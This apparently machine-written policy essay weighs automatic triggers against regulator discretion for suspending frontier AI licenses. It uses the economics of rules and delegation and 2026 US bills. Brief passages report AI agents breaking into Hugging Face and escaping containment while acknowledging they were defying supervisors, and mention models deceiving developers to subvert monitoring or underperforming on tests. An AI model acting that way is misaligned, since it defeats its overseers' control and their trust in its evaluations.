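# Automatic triggers or regulator discretion: how a frontier AI license should be suspended or revoked

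## Licenses, triggers and discretion: the terms and the law as it stands

A frontier AI license is official permission, required by law, to train or deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that would need such a license, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Legislators usually identify them by the computation they use in training, their spending or their revenue. Airlines, banks and nuclear plants have long operated under licenses, and the law in those industries covers both how a company obtains a license and how it can lose one.

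How an AI license should be suspended or revoked is an open question. Some would have legislators set the grounds in advance, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities or a number of serious incidents, so that suspension follows automatically. Others would let a regulator judge each case, which lawyers call discretion. A middle option is to set fixed conditions that require the regulator to decide by a deadline but don't dictate the decision.

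### What a license would cover, and what its loss would stop

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides the development of a frontier model into three stages: assembling the chips in a large computing cluster, training the model, and deploying it. A government could license each stage separately. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data centers, while OpenAI would hold one to train a model in them and then apply for another to offer the model to customers. Alternatively, a developer could need a single license before starting work and have to meet its conditions throughout. A government could also license only deployment, but make that license depend on how safely the developer trained the model.

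A regulator can stop sales without stopping training if the two are licensed separately. If one license covers everything, losing it closes the whole business, and a regulator may well hesitate to impose a penalty that heavy.

Suspension interrupts a license, for a set time or until the developer meets some condition. Revocation ends it, and a developer that wants to resume must apply again. Either one stops only the activities that the license covers. A deployment license would not cover a company's internal use of a finished model that it has not released, such as having it write code or help build the next model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model.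 Suspending a deployment license would not have affected that model, because OpenAI was using it only internally.

A half-trained model still exists after training halts, so the suspension has to specify whether staff may keep using it and how they must guard it. Smith's main worry about licensing deployment alone is that a foreign state could steal a model from an insecure cluster before anyone has applied to deploy it. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so revoking the license then stops only the developer's next model.

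An emergency order is a government order to stop or restrict a model immediately. It can exist with or without a licensing system. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary found "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A licensed developer has to keep qualifying for permission, whereas the work of a developer subject only to an emergency power is lawful until an official justifies an order against it.

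A regulator may also suspend a license for two different reasons. The first is misconduct, where the developer broke a condition, say by skipping a required test or guarding its model weights poorly. The second is danger, which can arise even when the developer obeys every condition, because a model can turn out more capable than anyone expected. Much of the AI debate is about danger, but most license law in other fields developed around misconduct.

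### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that has a legal consequence when it is met. In a hypothetical example, a government laboratory tests a model on a fixed set of simulated network break-ins with the model's safeguards off. The developer loses its deployment license if the model completes at least half of them, and gets the license back when a modified version completes fewer than half.

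A drafter can change any of that sentence's five parts without changing the others. The first part is the quantity watched, which here is a test score but could be the computation used in training, a count of incidents, or a missed report.

The second part is the level at which the trigger operates. Half of a fixed set of tasks is a clear level, but a level is harder to set for incidents. The FRONTIER Act as introduced, in the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, includes unauthorized access to a model's weights in its definition of a "critical safety incident". Whether that has happened is close to a yes-or-no question. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit deception, and only where the behavior demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The bill uses this definition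 for incident reports. If it were used for automatic suspension, someone would still have to judge how much risk is material.

The measurements for a trigger could come from the developer, an independent verification organization (an outside body that the government licenses to assess safety measures), or the government. The American government's testing body, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and two former officials said that its staff now report informally to a White House office. A trigger that relied on official measurement would currently rely on that office.

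The fourth part is the consequence, which is the subject of most of the disagreement. An automatic trigger requires suspension or revocation and leaves the regulator no choice. A presumptive trigger leads to suspension unless the developer or the regulator shows why it should not. A review trigger requires the regulator to examine the case and decide by a deadline, but does not dictate the result.

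The last part is how the license is restored, which can happen after a set period, once the licensee meets a condition such as passing a retest, or with the regulator's approval. If a fixed score triggers a suspension but only an official can lift it, the official still decides how long it lasts. Conversely, if an official suspends a license at their discretion but the suspension lapses after thirty days, the official must justify it again every month to keep it in place.

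### Two questions that "rules versus discretion" runs together

People often discuss this subject as one choice between rules and discretion. In fact there are two choices, and they are independent.

A law on suspending or revoking licenses involves two choices. The first is how precisely to define the ground for acting. A rule defines it in advance ("over 10^26 operations"), while a standard leaves someone to judge afterwards whether it was met ("unreasonable risk"). Economists have a theory of when each costs less. The second choice is whether the regulator *must* act once the ground exists, or only *may*.

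The exclusion of health providers from Medicare, the US federal insurance program for older people, shows that the two can vary independently. An excluded doctor may go on practicing, so exclusion is not strictly the loss of a license, but it works much like one because it closes off a large share of American patients. Congress put both mandatory and permissive grounds for exclusion in the same section of the Social Security Act. Medicare provides examples of three of the four combinations below, and US drug approval, which is a license to sell, provides an example of the fourth.

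| | The regulator must act | The regulator may act |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Medicare: a felony conviction for health care fraud brings exclusion for at least five years | Medicare: a misdemeanor conviction for fraud in private health care permits exclusion |
| **Standard** | Drug approval: the health secretary must withdraw it on finding that the drug is unsafe | Medicare: care that falls below professionally recognized standards permits exclusion |

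Only the top left cell holds an automatic trigger in the full sense. The duty in the bottom left cell begins only when the secretary has found the drug unsafe, so an official who does not want to act can postpone the duty by delaying the finding. In the top right cell, the ground is clear but the official may still choose not to act, which regulators call forbearance. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order belongs in the bottom right cell because "imminent catastrophic risk" is a standard and the Secretary may, but need not, act on it. A review trigger does not fit neatly into any cell, since the regulator must make a decision but may decide to do nothing.

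Mandatory exclusion from Medicare always rests on a criminal conviction, so a court has already established the facts beyond a reasonable doubt. No comparable institution certifies that an AI model is dangerous. In some cases, however, the health department can waive mandatory exclusion when the provider is the only doctor in a community. Legislators who made suspension automatic for AI developers would have to decide whether to allow a similar exception when hospitals or utilities depend on a single model.

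### How licensing entered the AI debate

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licenses. His position was not unusual at the time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that safety was then a top concern for many policymakers and developers.

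Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave the idea its first extended treatment. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and set out two stronger options, a supervisory authority that identifies and punishes violations or a license for deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models. They warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. They defined frontier AI by a standard, models that *could* have dangerous abilities, and conceded that it was too imprecise for regulators to use. As a first step toward a rule, they suggested identifying such models by a very large amount of training computation.

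That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included a licensing regime for advanced models. Congress did not enact it, and the states took up the subject instead. California's governor vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in September 2024, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. The state laws that passed are lighter and require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them.

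### The law in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to license frontier developers as such. The laws of California, New York and Illinois and the European Union's AI Act impose duties without requiring permission, though EU officials can restrict a model. China comes closest, since its regulators have required a security assessment and registration for many generative AI services since 2023 before companies offer them to the public, but this requirement applies to the public service, not to the training of a frontier model.

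In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of public use. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for the broad launch.

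In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime that is "voluntary" in name only. LawAI, a legal research institute, also describes a de facto licensing regime. The administration disagrees. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. The official has a point legally, because a mandatory permit would need a statute. Just Security predicted in June that courts would quickly frustrate any attempt to require a permit without one.

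"De facto license" seems a fair description of how the companies behaved, but this license lacks most of the usual parts. The administration finalized its framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A developer therefore has no published conditions to meet, and cannot know in advance what would lead the government to withdraw its consent or how to regain it.

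Two current proposals in Washington would explicitly license developers. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3 (press release, Targeted News Service), would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The National AI Charter Act, which is still an outline, would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*).

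Other proposals would let officials stop a model without licensing its developer:

- the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release
- the FRONTIER Act would pair its emergency order with a licensing system for outside verifiers, as the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) sets out
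- the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents
- a Senate draft would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than any of these and would prohibit the most advanced systems outright.

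None of this is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act, which was not among them, was still waiting for a committee hearing. Representative Ted Lieu wants his Kill Switch bill passed before this Congress ends. Any bill Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it, so the MONITOR Act has a month left to pass.

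Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that end a Senate filibuster. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and with every member voting, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. That would require up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Democrats have also not settled on a text. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which core ideas would make it into a final bill, or on whether federal law should displace state laws. To protect their jurisdictions, incoming committee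 leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the act in the spring of 2027, those measures would take effect in the autumn of 2028. For at least those 18 months, the power to stop a frontier model would rest mainly on the Secretary's judgment.

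## What the theory of rules and standards says

Lawyers have long argued about whether to settle a legal question in advance or leave it to an official, and in the 1970s economists began to analyze the choice in terms of cost. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) asked how precise a legal command should be, given the costs that precision adds and saves. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) developed the version of this analysis that later writers generally start from.

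### Writing the law and using it

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. To write a rule such as "at least half of a fixed set of simulated break-ins", legislators must first find out which score signals danger. They can skip that study if they write a standard such as "unreasonable risk", but then developers, their lawyers and eventually the regulator have to do it, and repeat it for each new model. Rules therefore cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

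Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper overall depends on how often people use the law. If a rule costs W more to write than a standard and saves s each time someone applies or consults it, the rule is cheaper after W/s uses. In a hypothetical example, a precise trigger costs $20 million more to develop than the words "unreasonable risk" and saves $200,000 in legal advice and hearings with each use, so it pays for itself after 100 uses.

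Suspensions alone would take a very long time to reach that number, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and even a strict regulator might suspend only one license every several years. A legislature that counted only suspensions would therefore write a standard. But a developer also uses the law whenever it plans a training run or a release and considers whether it could lose its license as a result. If five developers each did this five times a year, they would reach 100 uses in four years, which favors a rule.

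But the rule has to last that long. If the test in the trigger goes out of date every year, the government spends another $20 million each year to save $5 million. A rule also helps a developer plan only if the developer knows the relevant facts when it decides. Before a training run starts, the developer knows how much computation the run will use, but not what the finished model will score on a test of break-ins. So a compute threshold gives a developer much more certainty than a capability threshold, even though both are rules.

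Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Under a standard, a cautious developer may hold back a harmless model and a bold one may release a dangerous model, because both have to guess what the law requires. Clear rules help most with the things developers do for every model, such as testing it, guarding its weights and reporting incidents. They help much less with a danger nobody foresaw, because legislators can't write a precise rule for it. Kaplow's economic analysis therefore supports rules where a developer might lose its license for misconduct, but gives them only weak support where the reason is an unexpected danger.

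### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when it applies to cases that don't raise the problem it was meant to address, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. Under the hypothetical trigger set at half of the simulated break-ins, a developer whose model completes 60 percent loses its license even if it offers the model only to vetted security teams, who use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks. The same trigger lets another developer keep its license because its model completes only 45 percent, even if hundreds of copies working together can break into networks that a single copy cannot.

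Lowering the level to 40 percent would catch the second model, along with more harmless ones. The right level depends on which mistake does more harm. For a trigger meant to prevent catastrophe, that favors a low level, even if it causes many needless suspensions. Legislators can also reduce both errors by adding detail, such as an exception for vetted users and a second test with many copies. Each addition makes the rule harder to write and gives developers another boundary to work around.

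Officials applying a standard make both kinds of error too. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from when its content is decided. A legislature could write a rule with a dozen exceptions, and a regulator applying "unreasonable risk" could in practice consider only training computation. The relevant comparison is therefore between the rule that legislators would actually write and the judgments that officials would actually make with the staff and time they have, rather than between a crude rule and an ideal regulator.

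### The commitment problem

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that discretion can produce worse results than a rule even when officials are ideal. Fischer (1988) notes that until then, the general argument for rules in monetary policy was weakened by the objection that a wise official with discretion could always choose whatever the rule would have required. The work helped win Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

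One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people know this in advance. So they build the houses, and the army engineers then build the levees. The government makes the best available choice at each point, yet the outcome is worse than if it had committed from the start to never building dams and levees there.

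Kydland and Prescott prove the point with two periods. Social welfare S depends on policy in each period, p₁ and p₂, and on what people do in each period, x₁ and x₂. What people do first depends partly on the policy they expect later. An official who chooses p₂ only when the second period arrives takes x₁ as given, and so leaves this term out of the calculation:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

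Discretion gives the best result only if later policy has no effect on earlier behavior, or if that behavior makes no difference to society.

The same thing can happen with a license. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on securing a new model before release, and the public faces $400 million in expected damage if it doesn't. By the time the regulator discovers the omission, half the damage has happened and many businesses depend on the model. Suspending the license would prevent the other $200 million of damage but cost the users $300 million. A regulator who cares only about the public therefore waives the suspension. The developer expects this, so it doesn't spend the $100 million.

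If the law had made suspension certain, at a cost to the developer of more than $100 million, the developer would have secured the model. The regulator would not have had to suspend anyone, and society would have been $300 million better off. No one in this example is corrupt or shortsighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds this the surprising part of Kydland and Prescott's result, because people usually blame bad policy on greedy rulers or conflicting interests. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists bank regulation among the fields where the problem is especially notable, and forbearance toward weak banks is the best-known case.

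But if the trigger operates by mistake against a developer that did secure its model, users still lose $300 million and nobody benefits. With these figures, a fixed penalty is worth having only if it changes developers' decisions more often than it operates by mistake.

The argument also requires that the developer could have acted differently. It applies well to misconduct such as skipping a test, because a developer decides whether to skip a test partly by what it expects to happen afterwards. But a careful developer may find that its model is far more capable than anyone predicted, and the certainty of suspension can't deter that except by discouraging developers from training such models at all. Some legislators may want that, but it is a different aim from deterring misconduct.

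In the flood plain example, a law against building would solve the problem without the government having to threaten to withhold levees. The nearest equivalent for AI is to check a model's safeguards before its developer may deploy it. At that stage no hospital or bank depends on the model, so refusing permission harms the public less than suspending the model later would, and the regulator has less reason to give way.

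### How much freedom to give the regulator

Kydland and Prescott assume that the official wants what society wants, while a separate line of work begins with an official who knows more than the legislature but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström introduced this problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). In this problem, the legislature can't pay the official to behave well and can only decide which choices to allow.

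*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates the basic version of Holmström's model, which is easy to apply to license sanctions. Severity runs from 0, no action against the developer, to 1, permanent revocation, with warnings, restrictions and suspensions in between. The right severity in a given case, t, is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, and only the regulator sees it. An overreaching regulator prefers t + b, where b measures its bias. If the regulator imposes severity d, society's loss is (d − t)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

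If the law prescribes the same response in every case, the best response is 1/2, and the average loss is the variance of t, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the law instead lets the regulator choose, every decision is off by b and the loss is b².

A third law lets the regulator choose any severity up to a maximum. The best maximum is 1 − b, or 0.7 with a bias of 0.3. When the right severity is below 0.4, the regulator imposes 0.3 too much, and in all graver cases it imposes 0.7. The right severity in those graver cases ranges from 0.4 to 1 and averages 0.7, which is why 0.7 is the best maximum. The loss is b² in each of the less grave cases, which are a share 1 − 2b of the total, and averages (2b)²/12 in the remaining share, 2b. The average loss over all cases is therefore b² − (4/3)b³, for any bias up to 1/2.

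| Bias of the regulator (b) | Loss with a fixed response | Loss with free discretion | Loss with discretion up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, the limit makes little difference. At a bias of 0.3, discretion without a limit is slightly worse than a fixed response, and discretion with a limit is clearly better than either. At 0.5, the regulator always wants at least the maximum, so prescribing the maximum in law would have the same result.

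For a lenient regulator, who prefers t − b, the best law sets a minimum of b and no maximum, and the losses are the same as in the table. A limit on the wrong side has no effect. For example, a regulator who always wants to impose 0.3 less than is right will never exceed a maximum of 0.7, so the loss stays at 0.090. Legislators therefore have to decide which fault they expect. Someone who fears that officials will be too close to the industry should ask for a minimum response, and someone who fears a political vendetta against one company should ask for a maximum.

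Legislators who can't tell which fault to expect may need both limits. Laussel and Long (2019) study a politician whose preferences are hidden from voters, and conclude that the constitution should set a floor and a cap and leave the politician free between them. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet reach a similar result for a country where power passes between factions. Policy there varies with the faction in office as well as with the facts, and the limits reduce the first kind of variation but also some of the second. An AI license could easily outlast the administration that granted it, so this case seems closer to the real problem than that of a regulator with one known bias.

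Greater uncertainty about the right response usually strengthens the case for delegation. If the range of possible severities were twice as wide, the loss from a fixed response would be four times as large, while the loss from free discretion would still be b². That supports giving officials more discretion while the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood, provided the officials understand them better than the legislature does.

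Holmström's limits work on a continuous scale, but Anesi and Seidmann show that when there are only a few kinds of case, the legislature can do better by removing a middle option. They give the example of a jury that compromises on a lesser charge when the evidence for the serious one is unclear. A lenient AI regulator could compromise in a similar way. Suppose the right response is equally likely to be nothing (0), a temporary restriction (0.5) or revocation (1), and the regulator prefers a response 0.3 below the right one. With all three options available, the regulator chooses restriction when revocation is right, and nothing when restriction is right. If the law removes restriction, the regulator still does nothing in the middle case but revokes the license in the worst one, because its preferred 0.7 is closer to 1 than to 0. This halves the average loss from choosing the wrong response.

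This contradicts the common intuition that a regulator with more sanctions to choose from will choose better, but it holds only because the regulator is biased. An unbiased regulator would have used the middle option correctly.

### Principles first, rules later

Economists developed these arguments for laws in general. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider the choice for frontier AI. They compare high-level principles, such as requiring systems to be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as requiring tests for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. They find that rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who isn't sure what developers should do.

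They recommend starting with principles, though they think legislators could already write some requirements as rules. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely oversee developers' compliance, and that governments urgently build their capacity to regulate. Over time the approach "should likely become more rule-based". The right level of detail can also vary by requirement, so a country could have a precise rule on reporting incidents and a broad principle on safe deployment.

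Schuett and colleagues give no date for the change, but they list the assumptions behind their advice and say that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices, although their incentives don't match the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. A government could treat most of these assumptions as conditions to check. For example, once testers agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, or a security practice has become routine, the reason for leaving that requirement as a principle no longer applies.

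The recommendation depends heavily on the oversight. If a government adopts the principles but never builds a capable regulator, developers decide for themselves whether they are safe and secure, and Schuett and colleagues assume that developers have the wrong incentives. The American testing body has a small budget and is only a small step toward such a regulator. A weak regulator would write detailed rules badly and supervise broad principles badly, so its weakness is a reason against both.

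Their chapter is about the safety measures that developers must take, and a legislature could follow it without giving a regulator discretion over when to suspend or revoke a license. It could require developers to meet a broad principle, have an independent body inspect them to judge whether they do, and automatically suspend the license of any developer that refuses inspection.

### What the models leave out

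In Holmström's model, the legislature knows nothing about the individual case, but a law with an automatic trigger can refer to a test score or an incident. Suppose a simple test shows without error whether the right severity is above or below 1/2, and the law prescribes 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The loss falls to 1/48 (about 0.021), compared with 0.054 for limited discretion with a bias of 0.3. If the test puts more than about 13 percent of cases in the wrong half, limited discretion is better. The argument for automatic triggers therefore depends on how accurate the tests are as well as on how biased the officials are.

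Squared error also treats excessive severity and excessive leniency alike. Imposing 0.7 on a developer that deserves revocation counts the same as imposing 0.3 on one that deserves nothing, though the first mistake might lead to deaths and the second might cost a company some weeks of revenue. If errors of leniency count four times as much, the best minimum response for a regulator with a lenient bias of 0.3 doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6. In general, the minimum rises with the square root of the weight until the law leaves no room for discretion. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is many times worse than a needless suspension will therefore end up close to a fixed and severe response, but this conclusion comes almost entirely from the weight they chose.

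Treating severity as a single scale is another simplification, which Kleiner points out is shared by much of the literature on delegation. A regulator who suspends a license has to decide which activities must stop, for how long, and what the developer must do with the model in the meantime. The regulator could be too harsh on one of these and too lenient on another, and a minimum suspension length would not stop the regulator from letting the developer keep using the model internally.

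The developer in Holmström's model takes no actions, so it doesn't hide evidence, train its model to do badly on the test, or lobby the regulator, whose bias is fixed. Kydland and Prescott allow for people who anticipate what the government will do, but their argument doesn't depend on anyone deceiving the government about the facts.

The losses in the table also exclude damage done while officials investigate or lawyers argue, because the regulator in Holmström's model sees the right answer immediately and at no cost.

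Finally, an automatic trigger binds the regulator but not the legislature that wrote it. Kydland and Prescott trace the problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect what people do now. A statute is only a partial substitute for such a mechanism. If a trigger were about to shut down a model that millions of people used, Congress could amend the law that week, and the developer would have known that when it decided how much to spend on safety.

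## The case for automatic triggers, and what became of companies' own thresholds

Supporters of automatic triggers can concede that Congress might amend one later. They argue that while a trigger is in force, developers and investors can plan around it, the same rule applies to all competitors, and officials don't need the courage to stop a powerful company. They also argue that it deters carelessness because everyone knows the penalty in advance.

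### Planning and equal treatment

A developer that spends billions on a model needs to convince investors that it will be legally allowed to sell it. Under a fixed trigger, its engineers can run the official test during training and estimate the chance of a suspension. They can't do this if the regulator applies a general standard, because there is no set test to run and the official who applies the standard may serve under a different president.

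Any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In comments on a California report about frontier AI, LawAI compares such thresholds to a speed limit, which could be 66 miles per hour as easily as 65, and points out that governments set such limits in every other field. It also expects legislators will have to update the thresholds as the technology advances.

Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, outlines a possible system of fixed responses. He objects that companies define danger with phrases people can interpret differently, such as Meta's "significant uplift". He would instead assign a model one of four levels for each kind of risk, based on the tasks it can do. In his example for autonomy, a model reaches Level 3 if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The developer could not deploy that model without safeguards that bring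 the risk down to medium. A developer that expected a model to reach Level 4 before the next round of tests would have to stop developing it until safeguards were in place.

But a clear trigger is predictable only if the test result is predictable. Suppose a model would complete 45 percent of all possible break-ins of a certain kind, the law suspends a license at 50 percent, and the official test consists of 40 break-ins. If the results are independent of each other, the model has about a 32 percent chance of completing at least 20, in which case the developer would lose its license even though the model is below the limit. With 400 break-ins, the chance of this error falls to about 2.5 percent. The government can reduce this kind of error by adding tasks, but that won't fix a test that measures the wrong ability.

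Ayobami's list is also open to dispute, because a model reaches a level if it can do any unlisted task "of equal complexity or safety consequence", and somebody has to judge which tasks qualify.

His case for equal treatment is stronger. Each company now sets its own thresholds. Meta's framework applies safeguards only when a model has every ability needed for an attack, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it has only some of them. One company could pause a model while another releases a similar one, and the cautious company would lose customers. A single legal threshold would end that difference.

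A single numerical threshold can still affect companies unequally. If the law counts training computation, a company that finds a more efficient method can build an equally dangerous model and stay below the threshold. Ayobami accepts this and would let regulators examine projects between 10^24 and 10^26 operations case by case, which brings back some of the discretion he wanted to remove. The same suspension also hurts some companies more than others. A startup with one model might not survive three months without it, while Google could rely on its advertising revenue.

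### Courage and deterrence

An official who suspends a license takes the blame when hospitals and businesses lose access to the model. If the official does nothing, the public may never learn of a near-disaster. Officials therefore have a personal reason to wait, even if they have no sympathy for the company. An automatic trigger takes the decision away from them, and they can tell the company's lawyers and its allies in Congress that the law left them no choice. US banking law has triggers for weak banks for much the same reason.

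However, somebody still has to test the model or confirm the incident, and the company will pressure them instead of the regulator. In the example of the 40 break-ins, one disputed result could decide whether a developer keeps its license, so the laboratory's staff would need the courage to resist that pressure.

Deterrence is easier to quantify. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer C and a suspension would cost it L. The government discovers a missing measure with probability p, and the regulator then suspends the license with probability a. A developer that cares only about money takes the measure if C is less than p × a × L.

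An automatic trigger makes a, the probability that a developer is suspended once caught, equal to 1. Suppose a measure costs $150 million, a suspension costs the developer $1 billion, and the government discovers 30 percent of omissions. The developer then expects to lose $300 million by skipping the measure, so it complies. If the regulator suspends only 40 percent of the developers it catches, the expected loss falls to $120 million and the developer skips the measure. Raising the penalty wouldn't necessarily help a regulator with discretion, because officials may be even less willing to impose a heavier one. This argument is separate from the commitment problem, since it applies even when officials hesitate for bad reasons.

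The calculation assumes that somebody at the company decides whether to break the rule. In the Hugging Face breach, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and exchanged messages acknowledging that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A license law could not have deterred the agents, though it could have made OpenAI spend more on containing them, but only if OpenAI had thought an escape likely enough to be worth the cost.

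A fixed and very severe penalty can also leave a developer with less reason to report an incident or prevent another. If a developer permanently loses its license after one serious incident, it gains nothing by reporting the incident and faces no further penalty for a second. Fixed penalties that increase with the harm avoid this problem, but legislators then have to write a trigger for each one.

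### What the proposals would make automatic

Few proposals that people associate with automatic triggers contain one. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes three kinds of license in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a data center would need another to run more than 10^17 operations per second, and anyone building applications on a licensed model would need a third. A data center running at 10^17 operations per second would take a little over three years to perform 10^25, so the scheme covers sites too small to train a frontier model on their own.

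The scheme also prohibits four kinds of AI:

- systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks
- systems without a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the AI won't use its dangerous abilities
- systems that can escape the environment their developer put them in
- systems that improve or develop other AI systems

A developer that broke these seemingly absolute prohibitions wouldn't automatically be punished. The regulator "is empowered to" take away the developer's licenses, delete its systems and pursue it criminally, so it could also decide not to. A board would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down. The only step that ControlAI calls automatic is the approval of applications that add no significant abilities, which favors the developer.

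A drafting error in the American version shows why a mechanical reading can be dangerous. ControlAI wrote there that developers should not build systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which reverses the rule in the British version. A regulator with discretion would ignore the mistake, but if the text were a statute with an automatic penalty, a developer with an excellent safety case would have to ask a court or the legislature to correct it.

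In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It sorted AI systems into four levels of concern, partly by training computation, and required permits from a new federal agency for the more dangerous ones. The bill settled in advance who needed a permit, but left officials to judge whether a system was safe enough to receive one and whether to use the bill's emergency powers.

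Calls for international red lines are less specific. More than 200 public figures and scientists signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. The signatories offered examples but left governments to define the lines and decide what should happen to a developer that crosses one.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to an automatic consequence, because no official would first have to find that a particular model was dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a model that took at least 10^25 operations to train, or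 deploying one that was still unreleased. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

Most licensing laws let a company keep operating while the regulator does nothing, but under this pause, a president who never filled the department's posts would keep frontier development shut down, at least on paper. The pause also appears to cover harmless work, such as fine-tuning a released model to repair a security flaw.

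Once the pause ended, officials would decide individual cases. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

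The permanent prohibitions are absolute, but applying them requires judgment. The bill would ban superintelligence and also systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person if a user asks it to, so someone would have to decide how much capacity for deception would put a system under the ban.

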